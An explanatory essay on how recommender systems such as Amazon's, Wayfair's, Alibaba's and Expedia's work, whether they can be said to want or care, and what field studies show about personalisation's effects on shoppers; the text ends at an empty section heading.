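# Whether recommender systems have preferences or interests, and whether they can care about their users

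## What a recommender does, and what wanting and caring would mean

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items (products, films, posts) for a particular person. Online shops, streaming services and social media companies run them. The selection is usually personalised, meaning it depends on data about what the person bought, watched, clicked on or scrolled past. Unlike a search engine, a recommender can work without a query. Amazon launched the first widely known online recommender in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, as Arvind Narayanan recounts in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023).

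In April 2018 a Twitter user named Jac Rayner complained that Amazon was emailing her about toilet seats after she bought one there. She wrote that she had bought it out of "necessity, not desire" and did not collect them. The tweet drew more than 404,000 likes, according to *How Amazon Can Fix Its Recommendations*, a blog post by the software vendor Lucidworks.

A plausible explanation for Rayner's recommendations is that people who have just looked at toilet seats buy them more often than other people do, and the software had no signal that she already had one. People who tell this kind of story tend to say that the algorithm wants another sale, or that it does not care what the customer needs. Wanting a sale is a less plausible explanation, because Rayner was very unlikely to buy a second toilet seat, and a shop assistant who wanted her money would have shown her something else.

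"Does not care" can have an equally modest meaning. Narayanan discusses online advertisements that show earwax or toenail fungus. Hardly anyone clicks on any advertisement, so the advertising software registers a success if one viewer in a thousand clicks on the fungus out of morbid curiosity. Such systems, he writes, "don't see and don't care about" the people who recoil and leave. Here "don't care" means that the systems don't measure those people's reactions. Adding a disgust signal would not settle whether a system could care in the fuller sense of being concerned for another's good for its own sake.

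### From logged behaviour to a ranked list

Companies keep the details of their recommenders private, but the general design is public. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed it from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. They found much the same stages at all the major news and social media platforms.

A recommender works from a log of its users' behaviour, which grows quickly. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half the videos, leaves a record of her reactions to over half a million videos. When she next opens the app, the system starts with every available item that moderation filters haven't removed, and a fast, rough procedure cuts this pool from perhaps millions to about 500 candidates.

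A slower, more accurate model then estimates the probabilities that this person will click on, like, comment on, share or buy each candidate. It bases these predictions mostly on how similar people reacted to similar items. Predicting one person's choices from those of many other people is called collaborative filtering, and Amazon's earliest recommendations worked this way. These systems are less accurate for any single item than their reputation suggests. Narayanan reports that people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most social media platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok.

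The system then combines the predictions for each item into one score, usually a weighted sum. A predicted click might add a little and a predicted comment a lot, while a predicted tap on "see fewer posts like this" subtracts. Other terms can lower the scores of items that look like spam or poor journalism. The system sorts the items by score, then adjusts the list so that the top ten are not all on the same topic or by the same author.

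Before a company adopts a change to its recommender, it normally runs an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new version, another group keeps the old one, and the company compares their behaviour. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes an example from the short-video app Kwai in Brazil. For seven days, 7.32% of devices received videos from a new candidate-selection model, while a control group of 14.64% kept the previous model. Usage time per device, the core metric, rose by 0.37%, and the number of users still returning after seven days rose by 0.19%. These gains are small, but Zou and Sun note in *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) that even a 1% improvement can bring substantial commercial gains at industrial scale.

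Finally, the system logs what people did with the recommended items, and engineers retrain the models on that log. The log is partly a product of the system's earlier output, because people can only click on items that appeared and they pay more attention to those near the top. Engineers therefore have to separate an item's appeal from the effect of its position. How far this feedback loop narrows what people see is unsettled. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) cites simulations in which it does, but also evidence that personalised news selections are no less diverse than those made by human editors.

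### Who chooses the objective

People choose a recommender's objective, the quantity that engineers train or tune the system to maximize. Stray and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, Google and Spotify, describe teams that pick metrics, test changes against them, negotiate when one metric rises and another falls, and limit how far later changes may lower a protected metric.

Facebook's 2018 formula for "meaningful social interactions" shows how directly people can control a recommender. A machine-learned model predicted how likely each user was to like, comment on or reshare a post, but staff set the weight for each action. According to Narayanan, who worked from leaked documents, a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. In 2019 the company realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Some companies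 let an algorithm find the weights, but somebody still has to choose the overriding measure, such as user retention, that the weights should serve.

Companies tune their recommenders for different goals, depending on their business. Zou and Sun reviewed 228 industrial papers from 2020 to 2024, all with methods that had gone through live A/B tests, and sorted the systems into two families. Retail and travel sites typically tune theirs to raise gross merchandise volume, the total value of goods sold. News, music and video services tune theirs for clicks, time spent and return visits, which they turn into money through memberships and advertising.

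By 2026, AI agents were doing some of the work of tuning recommenders. *A/B Agent* (2026) presents software that proposes recommendation strategies, analyses live test results and adjusts the settings. On a short-video shopping service, it raised merchandise volume by 4.829%. *AutoLR* (2026) describes agents that debate, build and train candidate changes, with 1,586 completed evaluations in two recommendation settings. People keep authority over live tests and full rollout, and engineers selected the candidates for the nine recorded launch reviews. Such agents search for better ways to raise a given measure, and retailers were already using merchandise volume as a measure of success long before agents began to work on it.

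### Engagement, preference and two kinds of training

Engagement is recorded behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, replies and purchases. Companies use it as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters to them. A company may want advertising revenue, contented users and perhaps some civic good, but a program can't use these to decide which of 500 posts to show someone first. It can use clicks, because it gets that feedback immediately and for every item. However, people can raise a proxy without improving what it stands for. Until March 2012, YouTube tuned its recommendations to attract views, and video makers responded by putting sensational titles on videos that viewers soon abandoned. According to New America's *Why Am I Seeing This?*, the company then gave more weight to viewing time, and critics objected that this rewarded offensive and fringe material.

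Using engagement to judge what users want assumes that their choices reveal their preferences. A revealed preference is what observers infer a person wants from her choices, and a stated preference is what she says she wants when asked. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, illustrates the gap with his own taste in music, which he describes differently from what his listening record shows. Economists have tended to trust choices over statements. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, offer a counterexample. A party guest finishes a bowl of chips, and the host infers that he wants more and refills it. The guest finishes that too, then goes home wishing he had eaten fewer. The host saw accurately what the guest did but drew the wrong conclusion, because what the guest wanted in the moment differed from what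 he wanted on reflection.

Asking people what they want has its own faults. Stray and colleagues point out that answers change with the wording of a question and that respondents tend to give answers others would approve of. Surveys also reach only a small fraction of users, so companies commonly train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that there is a more basic problem than measurement. Researchers often justify recommenders on the ground that they estimate what people prefer and so help them get it, but Khosrowi and Beck think the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare (how well a person's life goes for that person) are related. That seems right at least about the party guest, because the host could predict his next handful perfectly and still not know whether to refill the bowl.

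Engineers build the predictive models mostly by supervised learning, which trains a system to reproduce known answers, one input at a time. The answers come from a log of which user saw which product on which page, and whether she bought it. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the log as closely as possible. Thorburn and colleagues stress that the objective at this stage is accuracy. Accuracy does not favour sales, since a correct forecast that Rayner will not buy a toilet seat counts exactly as much as a correct forecast that somebody else will. The system favours likely sales afterwards, when the ranking formula puts the items with high scores on top. Someone who says that the algorithm wants a sale is probably treating the forecast and the sorting rule as one thing.

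In reinforcement learning, engineers specify a reward, and training strengthens whatever pattern of output brings the most reward in total. Since the total can include later rewards, the system may learn to choose an output partly for what it makes possible. It might recommend the first episode of a long series over a better single film because the episode tends to lead to ten more evenings of viewing. A supervised model that scores each item by the chance of a click tonight does not account for those later evenings. Intermediate methods include bandit algorithms, which sometimes show an unfamiliar item to find out whether the user likes it, giving up a likely click now for information that improves later choices.

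### Four things that everyday talk runs together

The sentence "the algorithm wants me to buy this" can refer to at least four things, and they can come apart.

One is the user's own preferences. Rayner wanted only one toilet seat. The system has no record of that wish. It only estimates what she will do, and it can estimate her behaviour well without identifying what she wants.

Another is the objective. Research by Dokoupil and Peska, which *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites, found that people's beliefs about recommenders' objectives differ substantially from what the systems optimise. The objective can also change while users' wants and the company's interest in revenue stay the same, as happened when Facebook cut the weight of a reshare.

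The company's aims are broader than any objective and sometimes conflict with the shopper's. In *Steering via Algorithmic Recommendations*, Chen and Tsai (2021) studied the "Frequently Bought Together" box on Amazon, which both runs the marketplace and sells in it. Products sold by Amazon appeared there substantially more often. When Amazon ran out of a product and an outside seller still offered the identical item, the item's chance of being recommended dropped by 8 percentage points, which a difference in quality cannot explain. Chen and Tsai attribute the pattern to Amazon's economic incentive to steer customers. If they are right, a shopper who feels that something wants her to buy Amazon's version is correctly sensing what the firm wants.

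That leaves any preferences or interests of the system's own. An interest here is something that makes a being's existence go better or worse for it. None of the other three guarantees that the system has any preferences or interests. A company can want revenue and write that goal into a formula without the formula wanting anything, just as a vending machine's owner wants coins but the machine doesn't. Philosophers disagree about what a preference requires, though, and on the less demanding accounts a system that steers towards an outcome by varied means might have preferences.

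### Three questions for any recommender

To tell these things apart in a real system, it helps to start with the signal, which is the recorded quantity that engineers fit the system to. It might be past purchases, star ratings, minutes of viewing or survey answers. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi observe in *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges* that in online retail a "good" recommendation may be defined as one that ends in a purchase. A system can be excellent by this definition and have no information on whether buyers were glad they made the purchase.

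Whether a recommender chooses outputs for their later effects bears on whether anything in it resembles a preference, since aiming at a future state is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by wanting. The answer can differ between the software and the people who run it. Facebook found that sending more notifications increased engagement in the short term but reduced it over a year. A team that acts on such a result is choosing for later effects, even if each of its models predicts only one click at a time.

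A recommender with no preferences might still serve people well or badly, just as a guidebook can send a traveller to the right hotel without caring about anyone. Its effect on users therefore needs separate evidence, and company tests provide only part of it. Narayanan describes someone who enjoys an app for six months and then decides that it has done her no lasting good. Few A/B tests run that long, and by then the company has made so many changes that it cannot tell which of them made her leave. The ten outcomes that Kwai reported cover retention, consumption, engagement and the spread of content across the platform, so extra minutes that a viewer regretted would still have counted towards the gain.

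## Amazon: recommending from other customers' purchases

Amazon's early recommendation method is simple enough to work through by hand. Linden, Smith and York, who built it, described it in *Amazon.com Recommendations* (2003). At the time, Amazon had more than 29 million customers and several million products, and it had to produce recommendations within about half a second.

The usual approach at the time was to find customers whose purchases resembled yours and recommend what else they had bought. At Amazon, that meant searching through millions of customers while you waited for the page to load. Researchers had tested such methods on much smaller data, such as a film-rating collection with 35,000 customers and 3,000 items. Amazon could have saved time by searching only a sample of its customers, but the best matches in a sample are less like you than the best matches among all customers.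 It could also have searched for products with the same author or actor, but then someone who bought the *Godfather* films would mostly see other Marlon Brando films.

Linden and colleagues compared products instead of customers, and called this item-to-item collaborative filtering. Most of the computation happens offline, before a customer opens a page. For each product, a program finds everyone who bought it, identifies what else they bought, and calculates how similar each pair of products is. It then stores a table of the most similar items for every product. With N products and M customers, the running time could in theory grow with N²M, but in practice it's closer to NM because most customers buy very few things.

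When a customer arrives, the system only has to look up the products she has bought or rated, merge their lists of similar products and show her the strongest matches. The time this takes depends on the length of her own history, so Amazon could add millions of customers without slowing the page down. The method also worked for customers who had bought only two or three things.

### Ten customers and a kettle

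Suppose a shop has ten customers. All ten bought a phone charger, four bought a kettle, and three of those four also bought a tea strainer. What should the shop recommend to the next person who buys a kettle?

Linden and colleagues describe cosine similarity as a common way to compare two products. Each product gets a list of ten entries, one per customer, with a 1 for everyone who bought it and a 0 for everyone who didn't. The cosine is the number of customers who bought both products, divided by the square root of the two products' buyer counts multiplied together. It is 1 if exactly the same people bought both products and 0 if nobody bought both.

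This gives 3/√(4 × 3) = 3/√12, or about 0.87, for the kettle and the strainer, and 4/√(4 × 10) = 4/√40, or about 0.63, for the kettle and the charger. More kettle buyers bought the charger, but the strainer comes first because the division lowers the scores of products that many people buy.

The calculation doesn't take into account whether buyers were pleased. If all three strainers had rusted within a week, the result would still be 0.87. Amazon let customers rate their purchases, and the system used those ratings when choosing which products to look up for each person, but it built the table of similar items from what people bought together.

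The calculation also has no objective, since it only counts and divides. It is therefore hard to find anything resembling a preference in the table, unless association alone could amount to a goal. The people who ran it did have goals. Linden and colleagues call recommendations "targeted marketing" and compare the suggestions in the shopping cart to the impulse items beside a supermarket checkout. As evidence of success, they report that people clicked on recommendations and bought far more often than they did with banner advertisements or lists of top sellers.

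### Coincidence, heavy buyers and timing

Smith and Linden revisited the method in a 2017 retrospective article, which the blogger muratbuffalo goes through step by step in *Paper Summary*. Much of the article is about how to tell a real connection between two products from a coincidence.

In the ten-customer shop, 30% of customers bought a strainer, so you would expect 1.2 of the four kettle buyers to have bought one by chance, but three did. All ten customers bought a charger, so you would expect all four kettle buyers to have bought one, and they did. Kettle buyers were therefore no more likely than other customers to buy a charger, and the charger's cosine of 0.63 came entirely from its popularity.

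The system then has to turn the gap between the expected and actual numbers into a score. Using the gap itself favours popular products, while dividing it by the expected number lets obscure products score highly because of one or two coincidences. Smith and Linden chose to divide the gap by the square root of the expected number. The strainer then scores 1.8/√1.2, or about 1.64, and the charger scores zero.

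Someone who has bought a thousand things from Amazon is more likely than an occasional customer to have bought a kettle, or almost anything else. Kettle buyers as a group will therefore seem unusually keen on nearly every product. Calculating the chance of a coincidence separately for each buyer helps correct for this. If a fraction p of all purchases are strainers, a customer with n other purchases has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of having bought a strainer by coincidence. With p at 1%, that is about 2% for someone with two other purchases and 63% for someone with a hundred. Adding up these chances for all the kettle buyers gives a better estimate of how many would have bought a strainer by coincidence.

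Smith and Linden also thought the system should consider when and in what order people bought things. Someone who buys a kettle may soon need descaler, but recommending a kettle after descaler makes less sense because the buyer presumably already has one. Purchases also lose relevance over time, as baby toys do once the child is at school. Rayner's toilet seat is another example, since a recent purchase is a good reason not to recommend more toilet seats.

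They describe the system as people helping people, with computers in between. This is a fair description of where the information comes from. The program has no information about tea, and it links kettles to strainers only because three customers bought both. But those customers were not trying to help anyone, and the system passes on what they bought but not their opinion of it.

### What a purchase shows

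A purchase is some evidence of what a person wants, because a customer who pays for a strainer probably expects it to be worth the money. But she bases that expectation on a title, some photographs and perhaps a few reviews. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) points out that people typically buy a product before using it, and that the number of one-star and two-star reviews from confirmed purchasers shows how often their expectations turn out wrong. In a table of purchases, a disappointed buyer counts as much as a delighted one, and a gift counts as much as something the customer bought for herself.

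People usually rate a product after using it, so star ratings can reflect their experience, but recommendations influence ratings too. Only people who chose a product rate it, and recommendations affect who chooses it. Adomavicius and colleagues also review experiments in which researchers raised or lowered the predicted rating that people saw for an item. People's own ratings shifted in the same direction, an effect the paper calls "preference pollution". The experiments used predicted ratings shown on screen, so it isn't clear how much of the effect carries over to a box that lists what other customers bought. Still, if a retailer switched from purchases to ratings, the ratings would partly reflect its own earlier predictions as well as its customers' experience.

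Repeat purchases are better evidence that a customer likes a product than first purchases, because someone buying the same tea for the tenth time already knows what it is like. This works for groceries, but much less well for products people rarely buy again, such as kettles.

### How many clicks would have happened anyway

Someone shopping for winter gloves on Amazon clicks on a recommended hat. Counting clicks attributes that visit to the recommender, but people who need gloves often need hats, and she might well have searched for one anyway. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) tried to measure how many of these clicks the recommendations caused.

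The researchers used browsing records from September 2013 to May 2014 for 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing toolbar and agreed to share their history. A code in each Amazon web address showed how the visitor had reached the page, so the researchers could separate clicks on recommendations from searches. About 30% of visits to product pages came through recommendations.

They then identified days when one product's traffic suddenly jumped to at least five times its usual level. They found 4,774 of these jumps and kept the roughly 90% in which direct visits to the products recommended alongside it, mostly from searches, stayed fairly steady. If a crowd arrives at the gloves and some of them click on the hat, but outside interest in the hat hasn't changed, the recommendation probably caused those extra clicks.

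About 3% of the extra visitors clicked on a recommendation. If a page normally gets 100 visits and 12 clicks on its recommendations, a 3% rate means that the recommendations caused three of those clicks, and the other nine people would have reached the products some other way. Across the whole sample, Sharma and colleagues estimated that at least 75% of clicks on recommendations would likely have happened without them.

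They treat the quarter as an upper limit, because shoppers on a site with no recommendations would probably search harder. But requiring steady demand favoured products with less interesting recommendations, which lowers the estimate. The sample also contained an unusual number of e-books and popular products, and it covered only the "Customers who bought this also bought" box, which showed every visitor the same items. Even so, the result fits a randomised experiment that they cite, in which a Latin American shopping site switched its recommendations on for some of 600,000 users and off for the rest. The recommendations raised page views per user by 5–9%. If a quarter of all recommendation clicks on Amazon are causal, recommendations produce about 8% of its product-page traffic.

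The study counts page views because the toolbar could not identify purchases, so it can't show whether anyone bought the hat or liked it. It does suggest that Amazon's recommendations steered people much less in 2014 than the raw click counts implied. The recommender still saved a search for the nine visitors who would have found their products anyway. The other three saw something new, and whether that was good for them depends on the product.

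### From purchase tables to predicted baskets

Amazon has since added a good deal to the 2003 method. In a report on its profiling of European customers, Amazon (2026) states that a model assesses which types of product may interest a visitor, and that the model may use prior purchases or recently viewed products. The company's researchers describe one grocery recommender in much more detail.

In *T-REX*, Mokhtari, Asif and Zubatiy (2026) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, on about 900,000 shopping sessions. The model is given a customer's purchases up to a chosen point in her history and trained to predict which categories she bought from next, such as dairy or produce. It has no access to later purchases when it makes a prediction. An alternative design did have access, and its error fell almost to zero because it was in effect copying the answers.

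This is supervised learning, so the training objective is accuracy. Amazon's grocery business already had a much simpler method, which ranks categories by how often the customer has bought from them. For customers with roughly eight or more earlier sessions, this method did about as well as the transformer. The transformer helped most with newer customers and small baskets, where it could fill the gaps with patterns from other people's shopping, as in the kettle example.

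Once the model went live, Amazon judged it by other measures. Mokhtari and colleagues report that it had the highest click rate among comparable recommendation boxes and significantly improved sales and gross profit. The increase in sales was about 23% higher than is typical for an Amazon recommender. Since people rebuy food they like, grocery sales may reflect satisfaction better than furniture sales would. But the reported results don't directly measure whether customers were happy with what they bought.

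### A shopping assistant that customers can talk to

More visibly, shoppers can now tell Amazon what they want. Smith and Linden imagined in 2017 that shopping might become as easy as a conversation, with a recommender that knew you as well as your spouse or a close friend. Amazon introduced an assistant called Rufus in 2024, which shoppers at first had to click an icon to reach. In May 2026 it replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping, which a vice president compared in Amazon's announcement to "an expert personal shopper who already knows you." According to The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon puts Alexa inside the shopping search bar in AI push*, the new assistant answers by default in the main search bar when someone asks for a comparison or advice, while a search for "bananas" still brings up ordinary listings.

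Amazon said in 2025 that Rufus sent each question to one of several large language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's Nova and a custom model that drew on the product catalogue, customer reviews and customers' questions. Rufus could also look up recommendations from publications such as *Vogue* and *The New York Times*. It kept a memory of each account, so if a shopper had mentioned a golden retriever that sheds and later asked about a robot vacuum cleaner, the answer would stress pet hair. Shoppers could ask what Rufus remembered about them and correct it.

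Amazon now also uses a language model to edit product titles so that the features most likely to matter to a particular shopper stand out, for example by moving "gluten-free" to the front. According to AWSInsider's *Bedrock and Other AWS AI Systems Power 'Help Me Decide' Shopping Tool* (2025), its "Help Me Decide" feature recommends a single product to someone who has been looking at several similar ones.

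Stated preferences can fix some of the faults of a purchase record. One of Amazon's examples is an instruction to add a sunscreen to the cart if the price drops to $10 and the customer hasn't bought it in the last two months. This treats a recent purchase as a reason not to buy again, which is what Rayner needed. But a close friend would also know which of your purchases you never used. Amazon can learn that only if you return the item, review it or happen to mention it.

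Amazon's evidence for its assistant, Rufus, is mostly about sales. The company reported that customers who used Rufus while shopping were over 60% more likely to buy something on that trip. This has the same weakness as counting clicks on winter hats, because a person who asks whether a blender crushes ice is probably already thinking of buying one. Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* reports that Amazon has also claimed nearly $12 billion in incremental annualised sales from Rufus. This is a stronger claim, because incremental sales are those that would not have happened otherwise, but a purchase that Rufus caused can still disappoint the buyer.

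Prime members can tell Amazon's assistant to buy an item automatically when it drops to a chosen price, and Amazon says they save an average of 20% per purchase. This saves money for someone who would have paid full price, but someone who would otherwise have forgotten about the item ends up spending more.

### Paid placements

Amazon also sells advertising in its shop. In a report on its compliance with European law, Amazon (2024) describes its advertising service as "one way we help customers discover products they might be interested in". An advertisement may do that, but a seller has paid to promote the product, so "people helping people" no longer fully explains why a shopper sees it. Advertising and the pull towards Amazon's own stock that Chen and Tsai found give the company two commercial reasons to show something other than the best match.

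These reasons matter more when the list is short. A shopper who dislikes the first three results on a web page can scroll past them, but a text message has room for only a few products. On 6 November 2026 Amazon began letting a small group of invited US customers shop by texting the assistant, which can search, compare and complete the purchase. Amazon said that millions more would get the option within weeks, but did not say whether the replies would include advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now*).

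## Wayfair and Alibaba: what shoppers gain and lose from personalised rankings

Retailers rarely publish their ranking formulas, so outsiders usually can't look up whether a shop puts its most profitable products first. Economists can estimate this by comparing the lists shoppers see with what they then choose. Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024) did this in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, using data from a large online retailer's randomised experiment. The retailer showed some shoppers a personalised ranking and the others a standard list of bestsellers.

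### Working out what a ranking rewards

Suppose a shop scores every lamp like this:

score = fit to the shopper + weight × profit margin

An outsider doesn't know the weight. She can estimate the fit from which lamps people click on and buy, after allowing for their habit of looking mostly at the top of the page. An experiment makes this easier, because similar shoppers see the same lamp in different places. Say that for one shopper she arrives at these estimates:

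| Lamp | Fit | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Brass | 8 | $10 |
| Glass | 7 | $30 |
| Paper | 5 | $40 |

If the shop ignored profit, the brass lamp would come first, but the page lists glass, then brass, then paper. Glass ranks above brass only if 7 + 30w is more than 8 + 10w, so the weight w must be above 0.05. Brass ranks above paper only if 8 + 10w is more than 5 + 40w, so w must be below 0.1. An extra $10 of margin therefore raises a lamp's score by as much as between half a point and one point of fit would. Real lists are noisier, so researchers look for the weight that best reproduces many lists.

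Donnelly and colleagues found that the retailer's ranking put a positive weight on profitability, but that personalisation still led people to search and buy more than the bestseller list did. It also substantially raised consumer surplus, the value that buyers get from a purchase beyond the price they pay. A personalised ranking can therefore favour profitable products and still serve shoppers better than a bestseller list. In the lamp shop, the shopper loses one point of fit compared with a personalised list that ignores profit, because the profit term puts the glass lamp above the brass one. But if the bestseller list would have started with a lamp that scores 4 for her, she is still three points better off than she would have been with that list.

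A positive weight doesn't prove that anyone put profit margins into the formula. If high-margin lamps have better photographs, and the estimate of fit misses this, a ranking trained only on clicks will look as though it rewards margin. The assumed formula can also be too simple. Kaye (2025) avoided this problem in *The Personalization Paradox*, a study of the travel site Expedia, by training a second machine-learning model to imitate Expedia's ranking. This model is probably more faithful to a complicated system, but it doesn't provide a single weight for margin.

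This calculation resembles the way economists infer people's preferences from their choices, but it doesn't show that the ranking prefers profitable lamps, because it would give the same result if a shop manager had arranged the page by hand. It only summarises which lists are produced, so the aim could belong to the software, the manager or neither.

The researchers declared no funding and no affiliation with any organisation with an interest in the results. The retailer could review the manuscript before it circulated and ask them to remove trade secrets.

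### Two years of dining chairs at Wayfair

Wayfair is a large American retailer of furniture and home goods. It runs the website and sets the final prices but doesn't own the stock. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports an experiment there that included 9 million customers and ran from January 2020 to December 2021. If someone clicked on blue dining chairs and came back later, the personalised ranking put blue chairs at the top. A control group saw bestsellers whatever they had clicked on. Both groups saw the same list on their first visit, when Wayfair had no history to use.

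Personalised products typically filled the first 72 places, or about a page and a half. This pushed the 50 most popular dining chairs down to a median position of 74. People clicked about as often as before but made 2.4% more purchases, and Wayfair's profit from shoppers in this category rose by 1.5%.

Wayfair's extra profit from personalisation seems to have come from additional purchases, not from moving people towards products with higher margins. Regulators had worried that a platform might show higher-margin goods to people who seem less sensitive to price. Buyers in the personalised group did pay 0.5% more per item, about $2 on a $400 purchase, but Korganbekova and Zuber found no significant difference in how much profit Wayfair made from people who bought something.

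Wayfair's repeat purchases also give some evidence of how much people liked their chairs. Customers often buy one or two chairs and come back for more, and Korganbekova and Zuber suspect they are testing the chairs first. A week after the first purchase, repeat buying was about equally common in both groups. From 30 to 500 days afterwards, it was 2.2% to 3.9% more common in the personalised group. This suggests that those customers were happier with their first choice, but they also kept seeing personalised lists when they returned, which may have made it easier to find more chairs like the ones they had.

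The evidence that personalisation reduces returns is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports 10% fewer returns, but the regression behind this figure is about people in the personalised group who bought a product the system had picked for them. When people in that group bought anything else, they returned it about as often as the control group did. Shoppers were not randomly assigned to buy personalised products, so those who did may just have had clearer tastes. The effect is also small in absolute terms. The regression implies that the control group returned about 6.1% of purchases, so a 10% reduction means roughly one fewer return for every 180 purchases.

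Personalisation appears to have saved shoppers some effort. They were 1.9% less likely to use filters, and those who bought something did so in 3.6% fewer days. But at the retailer that Donnelly and colleagues studied, people searched more. Either change could be good for shoppers, since people may search longer when they see things they like or when they can't find what they came for.

Small sellers gained more clearly. Those with below-median revenue were 15% more likely to have a product on the first two pages and earned 20% more. Korganbekova and Zuber also grouped sellers by how many products they carried, and found that revenue rose by roughly 30% to 87% for the smaller ones and by 3% to 6% for the larger ones. A bestseller list tends to keep showing what has already sold, so a seller of unusual chairs has little chance of reaching the few people who want them.

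The experiment switched personalisation off completely, but privacy rules usually leave a retailer with some data. Korganbekova and Zuber therefore simulated a browser that deletes a shopper's history after seven days of inactivity, as Apple's Safari may do. In their model, consumer welfare fell from $25 to $18, and the most price-sensitive shoppers lost more. In a version of the paper from six months earlier, the fall was $25 to $18 in one place and $25 to $20 in another, so the figure is best read as approximate.

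Zuber works at Wayfair, which supplied the data, and a legal agreement prevents the paper from revealing the company's margins. Because Wayfair tracks its customers, it also benefits from evidence that restricting tracking would hurt them. Random assignment protects the basic comparison between the groups from bias, but not the choice of which results to put in the summary.

### Seven hours on Alibaba's homepage

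In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied 555,800 customers of Alibaba, the largest online shopping company in China. For some of them, Alibaba stopped using personal data in its homepage recommendations. Without these customers' demographics or past clicks and purchases, the system fell back on popular products. The top 1,000 items then made up almost 90% of what these customers saw in that part of the site.

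USC Marshall's summary, *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), gives the results as a 75% lower click rate on recommended products and a "whopping 81% decline in purchases". The 81% covers only spending through homepage recommendations, and total spending at Alibaba did not fall by 81%. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, analyses the same experiment and gives the averages behind the percentages. The click rate on homepage recommendations fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, and spending through them fell from 1.363 to 0.257 per customer.

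The same customers spent 0.584 more each through search, which made up for 52.8% of what the homepage lost. Yuan and colleagues put the increase in search purchases at 6.4%, so customers must already have been spending about 9.1 each through search, nearly seven times as much as through the homepage. Combined spending therefore fell from about 10.5 to about 10.0 per customer, or roughly 5%. This rough calculation leaves out other routes through the site, but 5% is a much better guide than 81% to how much less people bought.

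It also fits the evidence from Amazon that most clicks on recommendations would have happened anyway. Search replaced only 7% of the lost clicks but more than half of the lost spending. Presumably people who intended to buy something searched for it, while people who were just browsing mostly didn't.

Some of the lost purchases may have been ones the homepage would have prompted. Yuan and colleagues distinguish between customers who arrive with something in mind and those who decide what they want while browsing. When the homepage showed 91% fewer clothes, people searched for clothes 9% more. Customers who saw less of what had interested them also tended to type longer and more specific queries, as people do when they already know what they want.

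Without personal data, the homepage also showed over four times as much furniture and groceries, because these appeal to almost everyone. People then searched for those products 26% more. When a category appeared more often, they tended to use more general search terms, which suggests they had only just become interested. So a recommender can change what people want as well as help them get it, and the sales figures combine both effects.

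The experiment lasted only seven hours on an ordinary day in the summer of 2019, according to Korganbekova and Zuber. Customers had little time to get used to searching, or to give up on Alibaba and shop elsewhere. USC Marshall reports that browsing and purchases fell most among women, new customers and people from smaller cities and towns. Three of the five researchers on the main paper worked at Alibaba, as did one of the four who studied search.

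### When hotels can change their prices

An experiment like Wayfair's can't show whether personalisation raises prices. If a chair seller raises its price because personalised lists are bringing in keener buyers, the price normally goes up for everyone, including the control group. Both groups then pay the same higher price, so comparing them doesn't reveal the increase.

Kaye uses an Elvis-themed hotel as an example of the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten travellers see the hotel on a booking site. Nine would pay up to $120 a night, and the tenth, an Elvis fan, would pay up to $200. The hotel has to charge everyone the same price. It takes $1,200 if it charges $120 and only $200 if it charges $200, so it charges $120, and the fan pays $80 less than the room is worth to her.

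The booking site then personalises its list, so that eight of the ten people who see the hotel are fans. At the old price the fans would gain $80 each, or $640 altogether. But the hotel can now earn $1,600 by charging $200 and losing the other two customers. If it does, the fans pay everything the room is worth to them and gain nothing, even though the recommendations are still accurate.

To estimate the size of this effect, Kaye used records of 332,344 hotel searches on Expedia between November 2012 and June 2013. Expedia had shown about a third of the results in random order, so he could train new recommenders on choices that its usual ranking hadn't influenced. He built four recommenders. The simplest used only each hotel's features, and the most personalised also used each traveller's search, location and past purchases. He then simulated what would happen as Expedia adopted the new ranking,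 hotels changed their prices, and travellers changed their beliefs about what a high position on the page means.

With prices fixed, personalisation raised consumer surplus by 2.3% of booking revenue, or about $0.9 billion across all of Expedia's 2013 bookings. When hotels could change their prices, consumer surplus was lower than under the existing ranking by 5% of booking revenue, or about $2 billion. Hotel profits rose by 4.9% and the number of bookings fell by 4.5%. Travellers lost almost twice as much as the hotels gained, partly because some people who would have booked at the old prices no longer did.

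The same thing could happen with chairs. Korganbekova and Zuber left sellers' reactions out of their model because sellers see only their total sales and can't tell which customers came through personalised lists. But that may not protect shoppers. The owner of the Elvis hotel can raise his price without knowing why his guests have become keener, as long as he notices that enough of them still book. Wayfair sets its own retail prices, but it bases them on the wholesale prices that sellers choose, so sellers could still push up retail prices by charging Wayfair more.

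Kaye's result comes from a simulation based on one large hotel market more than a decade ago, and hotels can't add rooms when demand rises, whereas a chair maker can make more chairs. The effect could also go the other way. In slides on the same research, Kaye points out that a site could list two Elvis hotels next to each other, which would push them to compete on price. Listing them together would also make a purchase on the site less likely, so the site may not want to. Expedia had released the data for a public competition, and Kaye, who works at MIT, lists no co-author from the company.

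### What consumer surplus leaves out

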